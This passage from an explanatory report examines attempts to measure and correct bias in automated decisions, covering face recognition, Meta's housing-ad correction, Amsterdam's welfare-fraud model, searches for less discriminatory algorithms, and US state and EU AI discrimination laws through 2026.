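The re-audit added two companies that *Gender Shades* had not named. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, with overall error rates of 8.7% and 6.6%. Amazon's figure is close to the worst results in the first audit, which suggests that public criticism, rather than a general improvement in the technology, led the named companies to reduce their errors.

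The comparison has weaknesses. The first test did not include Amazon or Kairos, so they may also have improved, from a worse starting point. The named companies also knew which benchmark they had done badly on and could have tuned their products to it, in which case the gains might be smaller on blurred or badly lit photographs. Still, this was a favourable case for correction, because every photograph had a right answer and classifying more women correctly did not require the software to misclassify anyone else.

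### A stricter threshold for police searches

British police forces use face recognition to compare a suspect's image with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software gives each photograph a similarity score and returns those above a threshold. The government commissioned independent tests of the system in winter 2023, according to the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*. The National Physical Laboratory ran the tests and found that the software suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. Police leaders learned of this in September 2024, according to DESIblitz, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold.

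Police forces then complained that the stricter setting produced fewer potential suspects and successfully lobbied to overturn it, Liberty Investigates reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The public did not learn of the bias until December 2025, when the government published the laboratory's findings. The Home Office admitted that the system was more likely to misidentify Black and Asian people on some settings, the Guardian reported in *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025). The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had not known about the bias either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), it said it was disappointing that nobody had mentioned it despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

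Suppose, as an invented example, that police run 1,000 searches for Black suspects and 1,000 for white suspects. At a low threshold, the software returns an innocent person in 50 of the searches for Black suspects and 10 of those for white suspects, and the right person in 600 of each. At a high threshold, it returns an innocent person in 5 of the searches for Black suspects and 1 of those for white suspects, and the right person in 400 of each. Raising the threshold shrinks the racial gap in false matches from 4 percentage points to 0.4, but detectives lose 400 correct leads and Black people still face five times the risk of a false match.

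It is unclear how closely the real trade-off resembled this. A fall in the number of potential suspects overstates the loss of useful matches, because some of those removed are innocent people whom the police should never have considered. But missed leads directly affected the people who chose the threshold, while false matches harmed someone else.

### Correcting who sees a housing advert

In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook, settled a US Justice Department lawsuit alleging discriminatory advertising. Advertisers choose a target audience, but Meta's software selects which members see each advert, partly by predicting who will click. Earlier experiments had shown that this could skew delivery by race and sex even when the advertiser targeted everyone equally. Under the settlement, Meta built the Variance Reduction System to correct the skew in housing adverts.

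The system compares each group's share of all the adverts recently shown to the target audience with its share of the showings of this particular advert. Meta uses "variance" to mean half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares. If men and women each received 50% of the adverts recently shown to the audience, but 40% of the showings of a housing advert go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10%. Meta estimates users' race with BISG.

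Meta uses an auction to choose which adverts each user sees, and bids on the advertiser's behalf. When a group is seeing too little of an advert, the system raises the bids for users like those in that group, or lowers the bids for others. The settlement required variance below 10% by sex for 91.7% of housing adverts shown at least 1,000 times, and by race for 81%.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system from outside by running each advert twice. They labelled one copy as a housing advert, which switches the correction on, and left the other unlabelled. Because Meta requires real housing adverts to carry the label, they used adverts for hair products, golf, universities, insurance and financial services. Each copy had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours to an audience with equal numbers of Black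 and white men and women. Testing six adverts for two characteristics with three audiences gave 36 pairs.

Without the correction, variance by race was above 10% in all 18 relevant pairs. With it, variance by race was below 10% in every pair and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs even without correction.

These figures make the system look somewhat better than it is. Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's target, so they estimated it from the average delivery of the corrected adverts, and the delivery of those adverts was bound to be close to its own average. The raw shares are better evidence. Black users received 60% to 65% of the showings of the hair advert without the correction, and 43% to 44% with it.

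For the same budget, corrected adverts also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons using the hair advert, the correction reduced the number of people reached in both groups. Fairness researchers call this levelling down, because the gap closes without either group gaining. Advertisers paid for the correction without knowing it, because Meta does not report how the system changes their bids.

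To see whether these drawbacks were avoidable, Imana and colleagues split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For the large majority of adverts, the split campaigns reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. But this approach requires someone to target adverts explicitly by race and sex, and US lawyers dispute when a company may use race to correct a disparity.

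The settlement had other gaps. Its measure of variance is based on showings instead of people, so an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have no variance by sex. Its targets also give every advert equal weight, however many people see it. Using data on 32,867 political adverts, Imana and colleagues estimated that if Meta exempted the largest 19% of adverts, as the 81% target for race would allow, 79% of all showings would go uncorrected. They had no evidence that Meta did this, but the outside reviewer who checks compliance could not easily detect it. Meta pays the reviewer, subject to the Justice Department's consent, and supplies the aggregate figures the reviewer checks.

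Meta had voluntarily extended the system to adverts for jobs and credit, with no binding targets. When Imana and colleagues relabelled the hair advert as a job or credit advert, 55% to 60% of showings still went to Black users, and variance stayed above 10%. This result comes from one advert and three audiences, but it suggests that the legal target accounted for much of the system's effect.

### The bias that reversed in Amsterdam

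Amsterdam tested its bias correction on past welfare applications and then on live ones, and got opposite results. Its model, Smart Check, scored applications and sent those above 0.56 to investigators, who could demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of justified ones, and no bias against vulnerable groups. It consulted experts and sought feedback from people the program would affect, according to a news story republished by 1619 Education.

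Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes what happened. Lighthouse, an investigative newsroom, designed tests that the city ran on its own confidential data. The original model used 15 variables, none of which was sex, nationality or ethnicity, and gave these results:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
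| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Predictive value | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The table implies base rates of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for others, so no imperfect model could have equalised both the error rates and predictive value. These base rates reflected caseworkers' judgements, which the city admitted were partly subjective, rather than established fraud. The city chose to equalise the second row, reasoning that each group should bear an equal share of unjustified investigations. By that measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Western ones to be wrongly flagged.

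The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data, so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose the records contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom deserved investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. If nationality made no difference, the number would be 50 in each group. The developer therefore gives the cases that deserved investigation a weight of 50/40 = 1.25 if the applicant was Western and 50/60 = 0.83 if not. For the cases that didn't deserve investigation, the two weights are swapped. In the weighted data, half of each group deserves investigation, which makes the model less likely to treat variables that correlate with nationality as warning signs.

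On past applications, the correction nearly eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. But it widened the gap in predictive value and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct.

From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The manual process it was meant to improve had gaps in the same directions. The number of investigations rose, while the share that proved justified barely changed. In late November 2023, the city announced that it was shelving the project.

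A cut-off that was too low probably caused the excess investigations. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. A higher cut-off would have fixed the excess but might not have fixed the reversal, which Lighthouse could not explain. The reweighting may have compensated for a pattern in old investigations that was weaker among new applicants. Chance may also have contributed, since the pilot lasted only three months and Lighthouse gives no margins of error. The city couldn't compare the model with its caseworkers over the same period because the model had entirely replaced their screening.

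### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A developer can train many models and choose among them instead of repairing one. Different models often predict about equally well overall but make mistakes about different people, which is called model multiplicity. Retraining the same type of model on a slightly different sample can be enough to produce it.

Suppose an employer has two models for screening 200 men and 200 women, and that 100 of each would do the job well:

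| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Men advanced (capable) | 110 (80) | 92 (71) |
| Women advanced (capable) | 70 (60) | 88 (69) |
| Total advanced (capable) | 180 (140) | 180 (140) |
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 100 |
| Impact ratio for women | 0.64 | 0.96 |

The models are equally useful to the employer, but A fails the four-fifths rule and B passes easily. If the employer uses A, an applicant could present B as a less discriminatory alternative. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that multiplicity nearly always makes such alternatives available, and that companies should have to look for them.

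Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested a simple search:

1. Split the data into training, evaluation and test samples.
2. Retrain the same type of model up to 100 times, each time on a random resample of the training data or with a different random starting point.
3. Measure the gap in selection rates for each candidate on the evaluation sample.
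4. Keep the candidate with the smallest gap.
5. Measure its gap and its usefulness on the test sample, which played no part in the choice.

Usefulness here is the share of suitable people selected minus a weighted share of unsuitable people selected. On census records used to predict who earned over $50,000, the search cut the gap, compared with the average candidate model, by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and about 1 for random forests (which combine many decision trees). The random forests also became slightly more useful, while logistic regression lost about 1.9 points of usefulness. On a German credit dataset of only 1,000 people, where the gaps were already small, the search produced no significant reduction.

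Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, replaced random sampling with an exact search over linear models, which approve an applicant when a weighted sum of features passes a cut-off. An optimisation program searched for the weights that minimised the gap between groups in the share of good borrowers refused. The new weights could not increase the overall share of good borrowers refused or of defaulters approved, except by up to half a percentage point where the lender's original model was a random forest. The program tracked the smallest gap found so far and a lower bound on the gap still possible. Once the two were equal, this proved that no linear model within these limits could have a smaller gap on those data. The program reached that point within an hour in 14 of 18 trials.

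A lender could use such a proof to show that its disparity was unavoidable, but only among linear models with the same features and target. For example, a search limited to models that predict medical cost would have missed the health algorithm's main fault, which was that it predicted cost.

In all 18 trials, the search found a model with a smaller gap on the data used for the search. In one, the gap between applicants with short credit histories and others fell from 13.9 to 3.3 points. Most of the reduction held on a fresh test sample, where the gap was 10.2 points for the original model and 2.3 for the new one. But the new model refused 52.1% of good borrowers, compared with 51.2% for the original, and approved 12.6% of defaulters, compared with 11.6%.

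Gillis and colleagues report that the smaller gap held up on test data in 15 of the 18 trials, which they regard as evidence that the method generalises. That seems too generous, because in 15 of the 18 the new model also approved a larger share of defaulters than the original, and in only two did it narrow the gap without worsening either error rate. The results were worst on the German credit data, where the share of defaulters approved rose from 34% to 62% in one trial. Few lenders would accept that change as serving the same business purpose. The program searched on only about 200 people in that dataset, so it could easily fit chance patterns in the sample.

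### What the formal limits rule out

Laufer and colleagues concluded that most companies could not defend their model by arguing that no fairer one exists or that finding one would take too long.

The first claim is true only of extremely accurate models. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are capable. A perfect selector picks exactly those people, so its selection rates are 60% and 40%. To equalise them, it could reject 20 capable men, which lowers the share of capable people selected from 100% to 80%. If usefulness is that share minus the share of unsuitable people selected, it falls from 1 to 0.8. Any model that scores 0.8 or less therefore has an alternative that is at least as useful and has no gap at all. In general, the threshold is

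U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ the numbers of suitable and unsuitable people, b₁ and b₂ the base rates (with group 1's the higher), and λ the weight on selecting unsuitable people. With λ = 1, ProPublica's counts for COMPAS give a threshold of 0.91, while the tool itself scored about 0.30.

The theorem, like the searches by Bell and colleagues, proves only that a fairer set of decisions exists. A developer who does not yet know the outcomes could search in good faith and still not find one.

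The second claim is also weaker than it sounds. Laufer and colleagues proved that deciding whether a less discriminatory model exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case in a reasonable time. But they also proved that a developer with full information about the population can efficiently get as close as it likes to the best possible model. If the law ignored trivial improvements, the difficulty of finding the best model would matter little.

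How much accuracy a company must give up for a fairer model remains unsettled. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three tolerances used in practice: the fairer model performs within one or two percentage points of the existing model, within its margin of error, or better than the company's previous model. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) found in interviews that some lenders train thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest within a tolerance of 1% to 2%.

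### Why the fairest candidate may not stay fairest

The more candidates a developer tests, the more likely it is that the best result is due to luck. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 10 percentage points between men and women, and the developer tests each on 500 men and 500 women. Chance typically shifts each measurement by about 3 points. If these errors were independent, the best-looking model would show a gap of about 2 points, but its gap in use would still be 10. Real candidates make similar decisions about the same test applicants, so their errors are correlated, and the best result understates the true gap by a smaller amount.

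In experiments by Laufer and colleagues, the random forest that looked fairest of 100 on the evaluation sample was also the fairest on the test sample only 30% to 37% of the time. On the German credit data, the rate was below 2% for every type of model, compared with 1% for a random choice. A developer acting in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer. Laufer and colleagues warn against treating such a rejection as evidence of wrongdoing.

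The same problem affects people who sue. A claimant who obtains the data from a system in use can almost always find a model that would have been fairer to those particular applicants. A flexible enough rule can reproduce every correct answer in the company's old data and select equal shares of every group in the new data by memorising who is in each dataset, but it would be useless for the next applicant. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one reasonably projected to be at least as accurate and significantly less disparate, which leaves a court to judge whether the projection is reasonable.

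A developer also needs to know when to stop searching. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a rule that works even if the developer knows nothing about how disparity varies between models. After training t models, the developer can be confident, with an error probability of α, that the chance of the next one beating the best so far is at most

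1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

For 100 models and α = 0.05, this comes to 7.4%. If the smallest gap so far is 5 points, the next model can reduce it by at most 5 points, so the expected gain is no more than 0.074 × 5 = 0.37 points. The developer stops when this figure falls below a threshold set in advance, based on the cost of training and the value of reducing the gap. Applying the rule to measured gaps requires assuming that chance makes the gap look smaller than it is by at least as much for later best models as for earlier ones.

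On public data about income, employment and mortgages, Hays and colleagues found that after about 60 models, each additional model improved the results by only hundredths of a percentage point. In several cases, fewer than ten models were enough. A company could show a court such a calculation as evidence that it had searched enough. But the calculation would cover only the training procedure the company chose to repeat, so the company could run that procedure a million times and still have overlooked a better target or better data.

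### Lending with and without gender data

Most of these corrections require someone to know, or at least estimate, who belongs to which group. Kelley, Ovchinnikov and Hardoon, in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, used records from the consumer lender Home Credit to simulate lending under three kinds of law. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, an account by one of the researchers, gives the results:

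| Rule on gender data | Jurisdictions cited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders may collect and use it | Singapore | Least discrimination and higher profit |
| Lenders may collect it but not use it in individual decisions | EU countries, Canada | Rebalancing the training data reduces discrimination, at some cost in profit |
| Lenders may do neither | United States | Discrimination increases nearly 2.8 times and profit falls by about 0.25% |

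The comparison measures discrimination by differences in predictive value, which here is the share of approved applicants who repay. Women in the data were better borrowers than men with the same work experience, but they made up a minority of past borrowers. Without gender data, the model treats a woman with three years of work experience the same as a man with three years, and rejects her application.

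If the lender adds more women to the training data, or removes some men, the typical person with three years' experience looks like a safer borrower. The model then approves women with three years' experience, but it also approves men with the same experience who are poor risks, which lowers profit. Alternatively, lenders can use gender data only to choose a model's general settings, such as how many variables it includes. In the simulation, this reduced discrimination with a minor loss of profit.

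An international lender can also train a model in a country that permits gender data and use it to predict the gender of applicants in a country that forbids such data. The predictions were up to 91% accurate, and using them cut discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%. A ban offers little protection if lenders can largely get around it this way, though a US lender that tried might face a claim of disparate treatment.

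The results come from one lender's data, and they depend on women repaying more reliably than men. If women repaid less often than men with the same recorded history, a model given their gender would charge them more or refuse them more often, and a ban on using gender would protect them. The argument for letting lenders collect gender data for testing is stronger, because it holds whichever group repays more reliably. Without those data, a lender cannot tell whether its model treats men and women differently or whether a correction has helped.

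## What current laws prohibit and what they require

A legislature that wants to stop biased automated decisions can forbid unequal effects, forbid only intentional discrimination, require companies to take care and assess risks, or regulate a system before anyone uses it. To compare these approaches, suppose a software company (the developer) sells the invented résumé screener described earlier to an employer (the deployer). The screener advanced 40% of men and 28% of women, and it rejected 29 of the 50 women who would have done the job well. One of those 29 women suspects the software treated her unfairly.

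| Approach | Who must look for the bias | Who must prove it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on discriminatory effects (Illinois, California, New Jersey) | Nobody, though employers may have good reason to | The applicant or a state agency | Damages and orders to change the practice |
| Ban on intentional discrimination (Texas) | Nobody | The attorney general, who must also prove intent | 60 days to fix the problem, then fines |
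| Duty of care (Colorado's 2024 Act) | Developer and deployer | The attorney general | A report to the attorney general and possible fines |
| Notice and human review (Colorado's 2026 Act) | Nobody | The applicant, under separate discrimination law | Damages under that law |
| Regulation before use (EU AI Act) | Developer, before sale | The developer documents compliance and regulators check it | Correction, withdrawal from the market or fines |

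### Laws that forbid discriminatory effects

Since 1 January 2026, an employer in Illinois commits a civil rights violation if its AI "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination", even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The wording comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804* (HB 3773), which amended the state's Human Rights Act. The amendment covers recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, and applies to employers with as few as one employee.

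The screener's impact ratio of 0.70 would be good evidence of such an effect, but the Act sets no threshold. The new provision also contains no defence for practices that a job requires. Read literally, it would forbid software from applying a lifting requirement even when warehouse work made it necessary. Courts seem more likely to borrow the business necessity defence from existing disparate impact law.

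The drafting also leaves some doubt about whether the provision applies to all job applicants. It protects "employees", which the Human Rights Act defines to include applicants for apprenticeships without mentioning other job applicants. A court would probably protect the rejected woman too, because the provision expressly covers recruitment and hiring, but the employer's lawyers could argue otherwise.

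The Act separately forbids employers to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes. Zip codes are a well-known proxy, but this provision does not cover others, such as college names and the many weakly informative words on a résumé. It is unclear whether an employer that uses zip codes to estimate commuting time is using them "as a proxy".

Illinois employers must tell employees when they use AI for these purposes, but they don't have to test it or disclose how many men and women it selects. The woman would learn from the notice that software was involved, but not that it rejected capable women more often than capable men. She can file a charge with the state's Department of Human Rights and may later sue for lost pay and other damages.

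California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, give employers a stronger reason to test for bias. They forbid automated systems that discriminate, subject to the usual defences, and make evidence of anti-bias testing relevant to both the claim and the defence. A court or agency can consider whether the employer tested, how good and how recent the testing was, the results, and how the employer responded. An employer that measured the ratio of 0.70 and kept using the system anyway would be in a weak position, and one that never tested might be too.

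The Californian regulations also require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. An applicant has to bring a claim before she can request and see this data. The regulations define an employer's "agent" broadly enough that a vendor screening applicants for the employer may also be liable.

New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules under its Law Against Discrimination in December 2025. The rules cover employment, housing, lending and other services, and apply whether a person or a program makes the decision. An employer can be liable for a tool that a vendor built, even if the employer does not understand how the tool works. Writing the doctrine into state rules makes it less dependent on the federal government, which is retreating from disparate impact claims.

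Connecticut has added disclosure duties to its existing discrimination law. According to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026), obligations under the state's CART Act began on 1 October 2026, including a duty to disclose in legally required layoff notices whether AI was involved. That may help someone who is laid off, but it doesn't help an applicant rejected by the screener. The applicant would rely on the state's ordinary employment discrimination law, which Connecticut courts interpret much as federal courts interpret Title VII.

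### The Texas law against intentional discrimination

The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Under the Act, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove intent. The screener would therefore comply at an impact ratio of 0.70, or even 0.10, unless other evidence showed that someone intended to exclude women.

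Such evidence might be an email asking the developer to keep women's scores down. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so applicants can't sue under it. The attorney general can demand a description of the system's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs and performance measures, and must give the company 60 days to correct a violation. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have corrected, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not.

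A company has a defence if it discovers the violation through its own testing, or through an internal review while substantially following a recognised risk management framework. Companies therefore have less reason to avoid testing for fear of creating evidence against themselves. But the defence does little for the applicant, because a company without discriminatory intent has no need to test.

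An intent standard misses unintentional bias, like that of Amazon's recruiting tool, though supporters can argue that it gives developers a clear rule and doesn't punish them for differences they did not create. Deliberate discrimination by employers was already illegal, so the Act mainly adds liability for developers and gives the attorney general a way to inspect their systems.

It left the rest of discrimination law in Texas in place. Both the state's Labor Code and Title VII recognise disparate impact claims in employment, so the woman could still sue the employer over the screener. A developer would therefore be wrong to tell its customers that only intent matters.

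### Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado's 2024 Act, SB 24-205, would have required the developer and the employer to look for bias before anyone complained. Both would have had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", which the Act defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact. The Act would have covered important decisions in areas including jobs, loans, housing, education, health care and insurance.

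For the screener, the Act would have worked as follows:

1. The developer gives the employer documents that describe the training data, the screener's known limits, and how it tested for discrimination and tried to reduce it.
2. The employer sets up a risk management programme and completes an impact assessment, which must analyse the risk of discrimination.
3. The employer tells applicants that it uses the screener.
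4. If the screener contributes to a rejection, the employer gives the applicant the main reasons, a chance to correct her data and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible.
5. The employer repeats the assessment every year and after any substantial change to the system, and checks annually that it is not causing discrimination.
6. If the employer discovers discrimination, it tells the attorney general within 90 days.

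The Act would have presumed that companies that followed these steps had used reasonable care, though the attorney general could have rebutted this. Employers with fewer than 50 staff were exempt from several duties if they didn't train the system on their own data. Violations counted as deceptive trade practices, with penalties of up to $20,000 each. Applicants could not sue under the Act.

An employer that compared selection rates would have found the gap by its first review. But the Act did not specify a metric, so the employer could have reported that the screener had equal predictive value and concluded that it was fair. The attorney general could have demanded the assessment and challenged that conclusion, but the applicant would never have seen the assessment.

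### Delay, lawsuit and repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024 only after publicly asking legislators to revisit it, according to the National Law Review, and repeated sessions then ended in deadlock. Legislators moved its start from February to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Proskauer (2026), which advises employers, called it the country's most comprehensive AI law and described its requirements as onerous, citing the risk programmes, impact assessments and annual reviews.

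On 9 April 2026 xAI, which develops the Grok language model, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* summarises six claims under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, the Due Process Clause and the Equal Protection Clause. xAI argued that the Act burdened AI development and would force developers to stop seeking objective truth and promote the state's views instead on topics such as racial justice.

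The federal government joined the case two weeks later. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) claims that the Act violated equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact by race and sex, and because it exempted some discrimination intended to increase diversity or redress historic discrimination.

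The exemption protected some uses of race and sex that would otherwise have counted as discrimination, so an equal protection challenge to it was to be expected. The duty to prevent disparate impact, by contrast, did not necessarily require anyone to treat applicants differently by race or sex. A developer could have met it by removing an irrelevant requirement, or by choosing between equally useful models, as in the searches for less discriminatory algorithms. The Justice Department would answer that choosing a model for its racial results is itself a decision based on race.

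The court did not decide these questions before the legislature acted. Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked for a pause, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado granted in its *Minute Order* (2026) on 27 April. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the order protects companies from penalties and investigation for any violation up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction.

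Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and Polis signed the bill on 14 May. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both Acts, told CBS News (2026) that the earlier one was "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been ahead of his time.

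The new Act and its repeal of the old one take effect on 1 January 2027. The 2024 Act therefore appears to have been formally in force since 30 June 2026, but Weiser said he would not enforce it over the summer, and the court's order shields companies in any case. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that xAI's pending lawsuit could still delay the replacement.

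### Notice, records and human review from 2027

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments. The employer must post a clear notice that it uses the screener. If the screener materially influences a rejection, the employer must send the applicant a plain description of the decision and the software's part in it within 30 days. The applicant can then ask for the names of the system and its developer and the kinds of data it used, and can correct factual errors in her data but not the score itself.

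The applicant can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained to conduct the review, have the authority to overturn the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence, and not default to the software's output. The ban on defaulting addresses a real problem, since people in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues followed biased advice even when they thought it was poor.

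Human review can reduce a disparity without anyone measuring it. The screener rejected 40 capable men and 29 capable women. If 10 of those men and 7 of those women ask for review, and the reviewer advances all of them, the selection rates rise to 45% for men and 35% for women, and the impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.78. This assumes the reviewer makes no mistakes. Even then, most of the capable women remain rejected because they did not ask for review. The reviewer may also never notice a pattern, since each request concerns one person.

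The employer must keep records for three years, but only those reasonably necessary to show that it complied with the Act. The examples given are version numbers, change logs and documentation of significant steps to reduce problems. Since the Act does not require anyone to compare men with women, an employer could comply fully without being able to calculate an impact ratio.

The developer must disclose training data categories, intended uses, and known limitations and risks. It would have to tell the employer if it had tested the screener and found that it disadvantages women, but it has no known bias to disclose if it never tested. The 2024 Act gave the developer less reason to avoid testing, because it also covered risks that the developer could reasonably have foreseen.

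Colorado's ordinary discrimination law still applies, and complying with the new Act is no defence to a claim under that law. If the applicant wins such a claim, the court must divide fault between the developer and the employer. For example, if it awards her $50,000 and finds the developer 60% at fault, the developer's share is $30,000. The developer is liable only if the employer used the screener as the developer intended, documented or marketed it. Neither company can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination, unless the employer used the screener in a way the developer never intended.

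These rules on fault may turn out to be the Act's most useful contribution to discrimination law. A vendor that expects to share the damages has a reason to test its product and can pool results from many employers. But this incentive depends on successful lawsuits, and the Act does little to help an applicant prove that a disparity exists.

Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation if he thinks correction is possible, but not if the company violated the Act knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time post. That is a very small budget for overseeing every covered employer, lender and landlord in the state.

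The Act also leaves out several kinds of system that have shown bias in practice. It excludes advertising, so it would not cover software that decides who sees a housing advert. It exempts hospitals and other health organisations from the main duties, except when they hire staff. A patient passed over by an algorithm that predicts costs would therefore get only a general notice about the use of advanced technology. Insurers follow a separate Colorado statute on unfair discrimination.

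### The case for and against the change

Supporters of replacing the 2024 Act could say that "reasonable care" left companies unsure how much testing was enough, while the new duties are concrete. An employer knows whether it has posted a notice or answered a request. Applicants also get rights they can use without proving that a whole group fared worse, which matters to someone the software rejected because of a wrong date on her record.

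Critics can reply that individual rights don't reveal disparities between groups. The woman may learn that the screener gave her a low score and that all her data were correct, but not how other capable women fared compared with capable men. This seems to me the more serious point, because the new Act removed the only duty to examine the results for everyone. Still, the 2024 Act was never enforced, so there is no evidence that companies' assessments would have been honest or that the attorney general would have acted on them.

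The debate now concerns the attorney general's rules, which he must adopt by 1 January 2027. The privacy organisation EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in calling for stronger rules. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the October draft already goes beyond the statute. The Chamber wants, among other changes, a narrower presumption about when software materially influences a decision.

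The attorney general's office has said it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objects that this promise isn't binding and leaves the key terms undefined, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and when the duties take effect. The objection is fair, but the vagueness also worries applicants, because nobody can say whether the state will act if a company forgets to offer human review.

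On the same day, California will begin enforcing different rules under its consumer privacy law. These apply only if the software substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They do not cover a decision made by a recruiter who understands the screener's scores, considers the other evidence and has the power to overrule the scores, but Colorado's Act does if the scores make a material difference. California also exempts businesses below certain thresholds for revenue and data, while Colorado covers organisations of any size, including non-profits.

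Where California's privacy rules apply, a business must generally let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal it to a human. A tool used solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job is exempt from this requirement if it works and does not unlawfully discriminate. Employers therefore have a practical reason to test their screening tools, since they have little basis for claiming the exemption if they can't show that a tool meets those conditions.

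### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Justice Department's intervention in Colorado was part of a wider campaign. Barnes & Thornburg (2026) connects it to a December 2025 executive order that established an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws, and to a National AI Legislative Framework published in March 2026. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes the administration's concern that state regulation could stifle innovation and hold the country back in the race to develop AI.

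An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The administration needs either a court ruling that the statute is unconstitutional or an act of Congress that overrides it (preemption). The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Congress has not passed one since. As of early December 2026, the state laws described here remain law, and companies are preparing for Colorado's and California's new rules to start in January.

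The effect of a successful challenge would depend on its grounds. If courts accepted that governments can't require companies to avoid unintended disparities, the bans on discriminatory effects in Illinois, California and New Jersey would be vulnerable. The Texas Act would survive because it covers only intentional discrimination, and Colorado's notice duties would probably survive too. An argument based on free speech could have nearly the opposite effect, because it would threaten laws that require companies to disclose information.

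An act of Congress that overrode state regulation of AI would clearly apply to a state statute written only for AI. It might not apply to New Jersey's rules, which forbid the same discriminatory effect whether it comes from a model, a written test or a manager's habit. Legislators who want bias rules to survive such an act therefore have a reason to put them in general discrimination law.

### How the European Union regulates systems before use

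The EU AI Act treats the screener somewhat like a product that needs a safety check before sale. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must show that the screener meets a list of requirements, even if nobody has complained about it. This applies to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. One consists of AI that is part of a regulated product such as a medical device, or is such a product itself. The other consists of systems used for purposes that the Act lists in an annex:

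- biometric identification and categorisation;
- critical infrastructure, such as electricity and road traffic;
- education, including admissions and exams;
- employment, including recruitment, promotion and dismissal;
- essential services, including welfare benefits, credit scoring, and life and health insurance;
- policing, migration and border control;
- courts and elections.

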